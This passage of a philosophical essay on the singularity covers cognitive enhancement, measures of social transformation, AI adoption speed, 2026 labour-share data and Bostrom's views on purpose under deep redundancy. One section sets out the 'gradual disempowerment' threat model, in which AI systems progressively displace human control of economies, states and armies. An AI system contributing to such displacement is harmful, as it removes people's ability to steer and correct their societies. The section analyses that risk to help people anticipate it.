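Human minds have changed much less. Brain implants mostly restore abilities lost to illness or injury. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a 45-year-old man whose motor neurone disease had left him almost unable to speak intelligibly. After surgeons placed 256 electrodes in his brain, a computer turned his attempts at speech into text with 97.5% accuracy, at about 32 words a minute. He could converse with his family again, but at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary speech.

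Some implants have improved memory as well. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Hampson, Song and colleagues recorded the patterns of brain activity that accompanied successful remembering in patients with epilepsy, then used electrodes to reproduce those patterns. The patients' memory scores rose by a little over a third. Their baseline was the memory of people with a brain disorder, so this doesn't show that an implant can take anyone past the normal range.

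Drugs do even less for healthy people. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of many trials. Modafinil, which doctors prescribe for excessive sleepiness, would raise an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) to about the 58th. In *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023), forty volunteers took one of three stimulants or a placebo and had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. On the drugs they worked longer and tried more combinations, but made worse choices.

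The largest gains so far come from machines outside the brain. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge's work with Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Chalmers would count a person and a machine as an artificial system, and so potentially as AI+, if they were joined closely enough. But Alpöge doesn't fully understand what he and Claude proved, so it would be odd to call the capacity his. He is an expert with an extraordinary collaborator, and his own mind remains human.

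Chalmers thinks enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because neurons are slow and the brain's layout limits what anyone can add to it. On present evidence, people haven't reached even that stage.

### What radical enhancement might cost

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes *radical* enhancement, which would take people's abilities far beyond what is now possible for human beings. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argues that much of what we value has its value for beings with roughly our capacities, and that radical enhancement would cut us off from it. Suppose a woman has played chess with her brother every Sunday for thirty years. After an enhancement, she can see the result of each game by the fifth move, and she knows what he will say before he has finished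 thinking it. Nobody has harmed her and her brother hasn't changed, but she can no longer enjoy their Sundays together as she used to.

One reply is that people outgrow things all the time. Adults don't miss playing with toy trains, and the enhanced woman may find pleasures that she can't now imagine. But a child who grows up joins a world of adults, many of whom she already loves, while the first radically enhanced people would leave everyone they love behind.

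In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord ask anyone who thinks a large increase in intelligence would be bad whether a decrease would be good. Someone who says no has to explain why the present level is the best one. Agar can answer that people formed their friendships and ambitions around the abilities they have, so a large change in either direction would disrupt them. This is a good answer for people who already have such attachments, but it is much weaker for someone born enhanced, whose friends and pastimes would suit her abilities from the start.

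Agar also points out that we can benefit from an ability without building it into ourselves. Telescopes, for example, let astronomers see farther without altering their eyes. A world of superhuman machines and unchanged people might therefore give us most of what enhancement promises while letting people keep what they value in their present lives.

Life in that world need not differ from ours in kind, since nobody would have a posthuman capacity or need a new sense or way of thinking. If the machines found a cure for ageing, people's lives would change in kind, but the change would come from not ageing, and human researchers could have brought it about too, more slowly. The arrival of greater minds would directly change how much people understand of what they know. Most of us already rely on mathematics and medicine that we can't explain, but until now we could assume that some human could.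 That assumption would fail if machines produced knowledge that no human could follow. Most people's days would be much the same afterwards, but it would matter far more to someone like Alpöge, who had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis and wrote, on the day he announced the proof, of losing "a principal guiding light".

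## A society arranged on different lines

Even if machines knew things that no person could follow, people might still go to work, elect governments and worry about the rent. That would not be a singularity by von Neumann's standard, which is that human affairs "could not continue". To test whether a society meets that standard, we have to say which of its features would have to end.

The table lists four candidates, with the changes that people might mistake for the end of each.

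| Feature | It has ended when | Easily mistaken for its end |
|---|---|---|
| Most people live by selling their labour | Most adults of working age get most of their income from something other than work, their own or a relative's | A fall in labour's share of national income |
| Humans make the binding decisions | AI systems settle most laws, verdicts, investments and military orders, and people cannot in practice overrule them | AI advice that people check and sometimes reject |
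| Ordinary goods are scarce | Anyone can have food, housing, heating, travel and medical care without giving up something else | Very low prices for a few goods, such as text and software |
| Only humans act as parties to law and politics | AI systems own property, sue, vote or bargain with states on their own behalf | Companies, which have legal rights but act through people |

Nonhuman entities already take part in law and politics. Companies own property, sue people and pay for political campaigns, and in 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. But people run the companies, and two human guardians speak for the river. An AI system that acted for itself, with nobody to answer for what it did, would be new.

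Scarcity and human rule are as old as humanity, but living by wages is much more recent, since until about 1800 most people worked the land and ate much of what they grew. These features can also end separately. For example, citizens of a small oil state may live largely on payments from their government while human ministers still make every decision.

Saying that an old arrangement "could not" continue is a stronger claim than saying that it "did not". People might keep human judges out of preference long after machines gave fairer verdicts, or give up paid work while still able to return to it. The stronger claim is true only if nobody has the power to keep the old arrangement or bring it back.

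### Comparisons with past revolutions

Most writers on AI measure social change by comparing it with earlier upheavals. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition doesn't specify how intelligent such an AI must be or how long the transition would take, so people who disagree about these things can still use it. It also doesn't specify in what respect the transitions must be comparable.

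Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to make the comparison more exact. They begin with *practically irreversible* change, which no motivated group could undo even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Electricity is an example, because health care and trade depend on it so heavily that getting rid of it now would probably kill a great many people. They then ask how many areas of life a change reaches and how extreme it is for its time. This gives three levels:

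- *Narrowly transformative* AI could irreversibly change one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed war.
- *Transformative* AI could irreversibly change most important areas, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
- *Radically transformative* AI could also produce extreme changes in measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, or reverse trends that people had thought permanent.

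Irreversibility alone is a weak condition. People are very unlikely to give up the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878, but it didn't transform society. The levels therefore depend mostly on how broad and how extreme the change is. They also depend on what a system could do, so an AI might count as radically transformative before it had changed anything.

The levels rank changes by size, not by which of the four features they end. Electricity reached nearly every part of life without ending any of them. The industrial revolution didn't end any either, although it helped to make living by wages the norm. An AI revolution of the same size could therefore leave human affairs in a form that von Neumann would have recognised. Conversely, if a small country let AI systems vote, one of the features would end there without any visible effect on output or health.

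### The industrial revolution in six measures

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser settled on six measures of human well-being with estimates going back to about 1000 BC: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share of people living in a democracy.

Before the industrial revolution, global life expectancy at birth probably stayed between about 25 and 30 years. By 2000 it was about 36 years higher than its pre-industrial peak. Income per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for the cost of living, stayed between about $90 and $200 a year until 1800. It then rose to $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. For nearly all of history, nearly everyone lived in extreme poverty, but by 2000 most people did not.

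Muehlhauser used the historian Ian Morris's estimates of energy capture and war-making capacity for the leading regions of East and West. The energy each person captured as food, fuel and raw materials rose very slowly until just after 1800, then shot up. Muehlhauser used war-making capacity, an odd measure of well-being, as a proxy for technology in general, because a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods there. On his chart, the military differences between pre-industrial ages are too small to see beside the increase that came with industrialization.

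Muehlhauser concluded that no other transition in recorded history, good or bad, came close to the industrial revolution. After catastrophes such as the Black Death, life expectancy soon returned to roughly its earlier level. He was less sure that the industrial revolution caused all the later gains, and the early estimates are rough, but the differences are too large for reasonable corrections to remove.

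The same income figures look much less dramatic as annual rates. If income per person was $200 in 1800, it grew 0.8% a year until 1850, 1.6% a year from then until 1900 and 2.3% a year in the twentieth century. Historians usually date the industrial revolution in Britain to about 1760–1830, and someone living through those years would have seen no explosion in world income. The change became so large because moderate growth continued for two centuries.

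Muehlhauser found no long-run data on how people felt about their lives or how well they got along, though he considered both fundamental. His measures therefore can't show whether people in 2000 were happier or less lonely than people in 1700. They also show little about how people lived and worked. A weaver who left her own loom for a factory might appear in them only as a rise in income, even though she could no longer decide when to start work or how fast to go.

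All six measures could even keep improving while people lost power over their societies. Suppose machines did nearly all the work, ran the ministries and armies, and provided everyone with a good income. People could still vote, but every candidate would follow the machines' advice. Life expectancy, income, energy use and war-making capacity could reach record levels, poverty could disappear, and the whole world could count as democratic.

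### Adoption over decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan expect the social effects of AI to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, the adoption of those products, and the wider changes in organisations and laws that follow. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden advance in what AI can do need not suddenly change how people live.

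Electrification is the main historical example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from installing electric power in otherwise unchanged factories. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed hiring and training.

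Safety concerns also slow adoption. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after it had performed well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. Kapoor and Narayanan also examined about fifty uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, in areas like insurance and criminal justice, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

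They expect people to keep working, though at different tasks. In a World Bank conference talk with the same title, Narayanan predicted that most tasks would eventually consist of telling AI what to do and keeping it under control. He recalled that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades.

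This view combines two claims, that change will be slow and that people will remain in control. Only the claim about control contradicts von Neumann. If adoption took sixty years and ended with no employer needing a human worker, people would have had time to prepare but would still have lost their jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan present the claim about control partly as a recommendation. They argue that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to it, and that AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

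The main objection to the claim about speed is that people had to learn how to use earlier technologies, for example by redesigning factories around electric motors, while a capable AI could do much of the learning itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that highly capable systems might adapt to an organisation, learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own use. The review also lists obstacles that greater ability may not remove, such as regulatory approval, legal liability and public opposition. Air traffic control supports the sceptics, since it still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the cost of not modernising is enormous.

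Adoption can also speed up when new businesses replace old ones, because a founder with no staff has no organisational habits to change. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports a 20% rise in one-person firms in the United States since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed about the same. The Nasdaq Economic Institute attributes the rise to AI agents doing work that founders used to hire people for. New businesses can avoid the delays of slow organisations but not those of regulation, since a new hospital needs a licence too.

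*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, rejects the comparison with earlier technologies and suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is true, it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. The more serious disagreement is about superintelligence, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider incoherent as people usually conceive it. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They had also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The AI victory in the Metaculus Cup a year later counts against this prediction, though it was only one contest.

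The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI's effect on jobs but not their account of its dangers. By their summary, he thinks AI is abnormal because it develops abilities that even its makers didn't expect. They reply that their argument about slow adoption was never meant to cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. They rely on stronger defences throughout society to deal with misuse.

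Kapoor and Narayanan don't say what will follow the world they describe. They compare themselves to people at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but not about computers. So their thesis is a reason to expect the four features to last for some decades but not indefinitely.

### Losing influence without losing a battle

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if AI improves and spreads gradually.

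1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.
2. These systems also serve people because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
3. If AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, the need disappears. Deliberate steering weakens too, since a strike is no threat to an employer with no staff.
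4. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.
5. People may therefore lose their influence even if nobody plans it and every AI system follows its instructions.

The clearest examples concern the state. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a government funded by AI profits might be too. Even a dictator now needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. An automated army would remove that check.

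Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of the economy. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the states around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they depend on.

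This would be a deep change, but it need not happen at a particular date. Suppose that people make nearly all important decisions today and that their share falls each year by 5% of what it was the year before. It drops below a half after 14 years, below a tenth after 45 and below a hundredth after 90. The largest fall in any single year is about five percentage points. If output grew at an ordinary rate throughout, nothing in those 90 years would count as a singularity on the timing view. On the substance view there would have been one, at no identifiable date, because humans would no longer make the binding decisions.

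Other accounts of gradual loss include a dramatic event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes many small disruptions weakening society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Historians could date that catastrophe, but it would come after most of the damage. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, there might be no collapse.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could struggle to stop this even if they noticed it, because every protective step has a drawback. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals. Some remedies also create a similar problem elsewhere. If the state pays everyone an income out of the profits of AI, people depend on the state instead of on employers, at a time when the state has less need of them.

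Retired people complicate this argument. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them and politicians are afraid to offend them, so votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves, and a society with hardly any workers would lack that protection. Norway also weakens the comparison with oil states. It was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives.

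Others expect people to keep control by owning the machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that ownership doesn't guarantee lasting power when the economy changes quickly. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who could vote, inherit and marry into their families, so the example is weaker evidence that owners would lose power to machines.

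*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. But millions of people who had lost their jobs might elect a government that banned the systems responsible, or cause enough unrest to stop companies building more of them. To disempower people, AI has to take over their roles faster than they can organise against it. Speed therefore affects whether people could prevent the change, though the change itself would be the same at any speed.

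### The four features in 2026

Living by labour is the easiest feature to test. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 will probably be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) reports that a different official measure of workers' share also fell, from 53.7% in the first quarter to 52.9% in the second, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

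It isn't clear how much of this fall AI has caused. Labour's share was about 58% in 1970 and has been declining for decades, as unions weakened and manufacturers moved production abroad. At the average pace since 1970, it would take more than three centuries to reach zero. If it fell by 0.8 points every quarter, as it did in the second quarter of 2026, it would reach zero in about 17 years, but one quarter is far too short to establish a trend.

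Labour's share also doesn't measure how many people live by working. If output grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 50% to 5%, workers would receive as much in total as before. Employment is a more direct measure, and most people still depend on work. *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (UA.News, 2026) gives an American unemployment rate of 4.2% in September. Employers added only 29,000 jobs that month, though this may be partly because the number of foreign-born workers had fallen by more than a million since January 2025. Analysts at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI might displace 6–7% of jobs while businesses adopt it, which would be painful for the people affected but would leave most workers in their jobs.

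Young people may be the first to feel a change. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, an August 2026 paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found youth hiring also falling in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else is at least partly responsible. If employers do stop training beginners, the effect could grow, because there would be fewer experienced workers by 2040.

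A large number of users doesn't show that people have reorganised their lives around a product. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September, reported 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven. Use had grown much faster than *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* suggested a year earlier, when it argued that growth had slowed sharply once the curious had tried ChatGPT. But in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

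No comparable figure exists for decisions. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision, but nobody publishes either number for the whole economy. Software offers only partial evidence that decisions are passing to AI, since AI writes most of the code at Google DeepMind but people are still involved in most code changes. The one-person firms suggest that some founders now delegate to agents what they would once have delegated to employees, but the founders can still dismiss the agents.

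A human signature doesn't prove that a human made the decision. If a loan officer approves everything a system recommends, either the recommendations are excellent or she has stopped reading them. A bank could find out by adding a few obviously bad applications marked as recommended. If she approved those too, the system would be making the decisions, even though she signed them.

Software, pictures and routine legal drafts have become much cheaper, but scarcity has hardly lessened, and people still have to choose between a larger flat and a holiday. More intelligence would not by itself create more land in the middle of London, and building data centres adds to demand for electricity. AI systems draft contracts and advise officials, but they don't vote, hold office or own property in their own names.

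The clearest change is in how the economy divides income between workers and owners, and there are early signs of change in some young people's jobs and in who makes routine decisions. This fits the expectations of both Kapoor and Narayanan and Kulveit and colleagues, because a gradual loss of influence would look unremarkable at the start. Their predictions differ more about what would happen if workers' share of income kept falling for twenty years. If people stay in control, a majority that wanted higher taxes on AI companies could still get them by voting. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, elections might continue as usual without the taxes going up.

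## Lives with different purposes and feelings

Someone could keep her vote and draw a good income from AI profits but have nothing to do that anyone needed. Kurzweil's definition of the singularity covers her case, since he expects the concepts that give meaning to people's lives to change. He thinks our urge to extend our physical and mental reach beyond present limits will remain human. But if machines could extend that reach better than we can, people would have little part in extending it either.

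The idea is that people would live for different things and that life would feel different from the inside. Either claim could be true without the other.

### When nobody needs your effort

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that advanced AI goes well and asks what people would then do. He distinguishes two conditions, as Hammerton (2024) explains in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do virtually all the paid work. In *deep redundancy*, they do almost everything better than people can, including the things people do for their own benefit. Under shallow redundancy, a woman still has to run to get fit and study to learn Portuguese. Under deep redundancy, tiny robots could condition her muscles while she slept, and a machine could write Portuguese into her brain.

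Raising children might become redundant too. In *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute parent, so people who indulged in "DIY parenting" would slightly harm their children.

Studying would probably be among the last activities to become unnecessary. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom explains that to give someone knowledge without study, a machine would have to read her synapses, perhaps trillions of them, and work out what they encode. It would then have to change them without damaging what she already knows or altering her personality too much. He thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this.

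Wealth alone doesn't bring even shallow redundancy. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people would be four to eight times richer and would barely need to work. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom guesses that people work only about 25% less, because they used most of the gains to consume more. Some wants can never be satisfied, as when two billionaires both want the longest yacht. But wanting more money keeps people in work only if somebody will pay for their labour, and hardly anybody would if machines were better and cheaper. Bostrom's exceptions include priests, prostitutes and politicians, because people might insist on a human in those roles.

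### The argument that purpose would disappear

The worry about deep redundancy rests on two premises:

1. A life has purpose only if the person's efforts make a difference to something worthwhile.
2. Under deep redundancy, machines would achieve anything worthwhile at least as well without her efforts.

It follows that her efforts would make no difference and her life would have no purpose.

An effort can be worthwhile even if someone else could have made it. A surgeon who saves a patient has done something worthwhile even if an equally good colleague was free that night. But under deep redundancy a machine would operate better than she could, so she would put her patient in more danger by operating herself. Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, makes the same point about driving. If self-driving cars are safer, someone who insists on driving puts other people at needless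 risk, so she may have a duty to stop. The argument is therefore hard to answer for medicine, science and the relief of poverty, where the result matters most.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning supports the first premise. As Hammerton describes the theory, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom replies that a person can also love and appreciate what is good, and that a utopia would give her more to appreciate. This is plausible as an account of a good life but less so as an account of purpose. Someone who admires a hospital may be living well, but her admiration doesn't give her a purpose in the way that a nurse's work does.

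The second premise fails for games. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could walk to the hole and drop the ball in, but she uses a club because otherwise she wouldn't be playing golf. Suits distinguished the *prelusory goal*, which anyone can describe without mentioning the game (here, getting the ball in the hole), from the *lusory goal*, which is winning. A machine could put the ball in every hole for her, but it couldn't win her match for her, because she can win only by playing.

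According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom suggests religious ritual as a purpose that would survive, since no robot can fast for us on Yom Kippur. The reviewer wonders how anyone could pray without unmet needs, or repent if technology could remove the inclination to sin. Having no unmet needs is a serious difficulty for prayers that ask for something, but it matters less for prayers of thanks, since a believer whose needs are all met has more to be thankful for.

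Love is the most important case and the most complicated. Bostrom told Bi that even if a robot could take a parent's place without anyone noticing, something valuable would be lost, because the relationship between parent and child would not continue. A daughter who calls her father wants to talk to him, even if a machine could offer better conversation. But a loving parent also wants what is best for his child, and that gives him a reason to let a machine take over. If a machine were much better at settling a baby at three in the morning, a loving father might let it do that and still want to read to her himself.

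So the argument shows only that people would lose the purposes that depend on a result someone or something else could bring about. For many people, these include their life's work.

### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom offers several remedies, each of which adds something that the one before it lacks.

| Remedy | What it would involve | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Safe drugs or changes to the brain that make people feel extremely good | Anything to feel good about |
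| Absorbing experience | Enhanced minds that take pleasure in beauty, truth or goodness | Anything to do |
| Self-imposed purposes | Goals that a person can reach only by limited means, as in golf | A reason for the goal beyond her own choice |
| Purposes set by others or by a culture | A friend's wish, or a tradition that people must carry on themselves | Importance, if people invented the need to give one another something to do |

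The first two remedies might compensate for the loss of purpose, though they don't restore it. Bostrom thinks people who look down on pleasure might change their minds if they could sample what advanced technology would offer. He also defends quieter satisfactions. A cup of tea, for example, might be as good on someone's 200th birthday as on their 100th. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh pleasure and beauty against missing purpose, so readers can't tell whether they would make up for it.

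The last remedy works because some people want a particular person to do a particular thing. If Ben wants Ana to climb a mountain herself, and Ana wants Ben to have what he wants, she has a reason to climb even if a helicopter could take her to the top. Astral Codex Ten finds this gimmicky when Ben has adopted the wish only to give Ana something to do, but many such wishes are sincere. A couple who ask a friend to speak at their wedding would be disappointed if an AI wrote the speech, however good it was, because they wanted to know what the friend would say.

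Bostrom expects people to notice further reasons for acting, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these reasons to stars, and urgent needs to the sun that hides them by day. He may be right, but nobody can yet say how many such reasons there are.

### A life of games

Suits goes further than Bostrom, arguing in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that in a perfect utopia there would be nothing to do except play games. Danaher defends a similar life because of a paradox he sees in automation. It could free people from work, which he thinks is bad for most workers and getting worse, but machines able to end work would also take over scientific discovery and much of the helping of others, which people might have hoped to do with their free time. People could try to keep up by enhancing themselves, but this might fail, or it might succeed and draw them back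 into work. He therefore recommends withdrawing into games, family and friendships.

Danaher uses "game" in nearly the same sense as Suits, but adds the condition that a game is *trivial*, meaning that winning serves no larger purpose. The skills, friendships and disappointments are still real. His main argument is that a life devoted to mastering a skill, such as chess or furniture-making, is a good one, and that the need to make money distorts it, for instance by pushing a cabinetmaker towards cheap mass production. A world of games would remove that pressure. He adds that such a life would leave people freer to choose their own aims and to do new things with others. He concedes that people would still compete for fame and status.

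The argument from craft is stronger for chess than for furniture. A cabinetmaker may care about the joints for their own sake, but many cabinetmakers also take pride in making something a family needs. They would have less reason for that pride if every family already had a better table, although a friend might still treasure the table because of who made it.

Suits himself doubted that people could live like this. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* quotes the passage in which the inhabitants of his utopia decide that a life made up only of games is "scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves that houses built by people are worth more than those built by computers, and eventually ban computer-built houses. Carpentry then becomes serious work again, which ends the utopia.

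Chess provides some evidence against this. Machines have beaten the best players for more than 25 years, and people still devote their lives to the game. But professionals earn a living from chess and amateurs have other jobs, so neither group has to find everything that matters to them in a game.

Christopher Yorke (2018) objects that Suits's utopia depends on a culture we can't imagine. As Danaher explains the objection on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), we could understand the utopia only if we had a clear sense of what its games would be like, and we don't. That standard is too strict, because someone in 1900 who couldn't have described a video game could still have understood that people would one day play new games. But Yorke's objection does give us reason not to be confident that the games would be good enough to fill a life.

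Deep redundancy would partly meet the concepts criterion for a change in kind. Nobody could earn a living, have a vocation in medicine or be the family's provider, just as no Crow warrior could count coup after the wars ended. But people could still be loyal friends, devout believers or bad losers.

### People without work today

Many people already live without paid work, and the unemployed mostly fare badly. Paul and Moser (2009) pooled 237 studies that compared people at a single point in time and 87 that followed people over time. Unemployed people were about half a standard deviation more distressed than people with jobs, so the average unemployed person was more distressed than roughly 70% of the employed. About 34% of the unemployed had psychological problems, compared with 16% of the employed. Distressed people may be more likely to lose their jobs, but the studies that followed people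 over time suggested that unemployment also causes distress.

Lost income can't easily explain all of this. McKee-Ryan, Song and colleagues (2005), in *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment*, combined 104 studies and found that the size of unemployment benefits made no clear difference to the link between unemployment and mental health. Unemployed people's mental health was more strongly related to how central work was to their lives than to their education or age. But Paul and Moser found larger effects in countries with weak protection for the unemployed, so money probably matters too.

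In *Changing Identity* (2014), the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used an annual survey of the same German households to study how retirement affects life satisfaction. Unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had no job before or after. The satisfaction of people who retired from a job changed little on average. The economists suggested that unemployed people feel they are failing to do what society expects of them, and that this expectation disappears when they retire.

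Lottery winners have money without having lost a job. In a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and his colleagues, 22 winners rated their happiness at 4.00 on average on a scale from 0 to 5, and 22 people from the same area rated theirs at 3.82. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance. Better evidence comes from Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020), who surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Because chance had decided who won, they could compare people who won large prizes with similar players who won less or nothing. Those who won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and this didn't fade over time, though the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. A related Swedish study found that winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize, or about $1,000 for someone who won $100,000, so most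 winners had not stopped working.

This evidence is hard to apply to a world without work. An unemployed man has neighbours with jobs, but if nobody had a job he would have no reason to feel he was falling short, so the figures for unemployment may exaggerate the harm. The figures for retired people and lottery winners may make life without work look better than it would be. Retired people can look back on a career and mind their grandchildren while the parents are at work, and lottery winners can go on working.

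Danaher cites basic-income experiments in which people received money without having to work and did not become idle. Most paid modest sums for a limited time, and he accepts that nobody can yet run the experiment that matters. A better experiment than these would guarantee everyone in a town a good income for life and follow the children who grew up there. Even this would test only shallow redundancy, because the townspeople would still have to exercise, study and look after one another.

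### Feelings outside the present range

Some writers expect the larger change to be in how life feels. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce argues that people could raise their *hedonic set-point*, the level of mood a person tends to return to after good or bad events. Parents could choose embryos with genes for a cheerful temperament, and adults could later edit their own genes. Eventually, he thinks, people could make unpleasant experience physically impossible and reach states "glorious beyond human imagination". Choosing embryos might take hundreds or thousands of years to transform humanity, so Pearce calls this a "momentous discontinuity" but not a "BioSingularity".

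Raising everyone's mood differs from creating new feelings. Suppose a woman's moods now range from −5 to +5, with zero as neutral, and engineers raise them all by six. A holiday would still feel better than a quarrel, so her feelings could guide her as they do now, but she would never suffer. Each mood would change only in degree, though the change would cross one obvious threshold, the end of suffering. A feeling unlike any in present life would be a change in kind on the experience criterion, as a new sense would be.

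Bostrom's account of emotional capacity includes responding fittingly to events as well as enjoying life. The woman whose moods never fall below +1 may be unable to respond fittingly to a loss, because at her child's funeral she would feel worse than usual but still slightly good. Pearce could answer that she would feel the loss as a steep drop in mood, but grief seems to be more than a smaller amount of pleasure.

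The biology is also uncertain. Pearce describes mice with extra copies of a gene that helps learning. They learned better but also seemed more sensitive to pain. He suggests that a person who made this change might offset the added sensitivity with a variant of another gene, SCN9A, that raises the pain threshold. Some mutations in SCN9A prevent people from feeling any pain, and people born with them often injure themselves badly because nothing warns them to stop.

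Pearce also says that the new states are mostly unknown, but that mastery of the brain's reward circuits can guarantee they will be wonderful. Both claims could be true if engineers could make any experience pleasant without changing the rest of it, but nobody has established that they can.

The best-known objection to valuing life by how it feels comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank with electrodes in her brain. She would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. He thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make.

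This counts against spending one's life in a pleasant simulation, but less strongly against a higher set-point, since a woman with a cheerful temperament can still write a real novel and have real friends. Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would produce any result in the world that a person could have produced herself. He thought people would still want to live their own lives. Bostrom's worry about deep redundancy is much the same.

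People may refuse to plug in partly because they are attached to the lives they have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along. When told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay connected. If people valued contact with reality above everything else, nearly all should have chosen to leave. Still, just over half chose a reality they knew nothing about, so contact with reality evidently mattered to many of them.

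### Who could judge

John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. By this standard, nobody alive can judge Pearce's future states. People who had reached them might be poor judges too, because the change could have altered their tastes, as in Paul's vampire example. They might also crave the new state without enjoying it much, as some addicts crave a drug.

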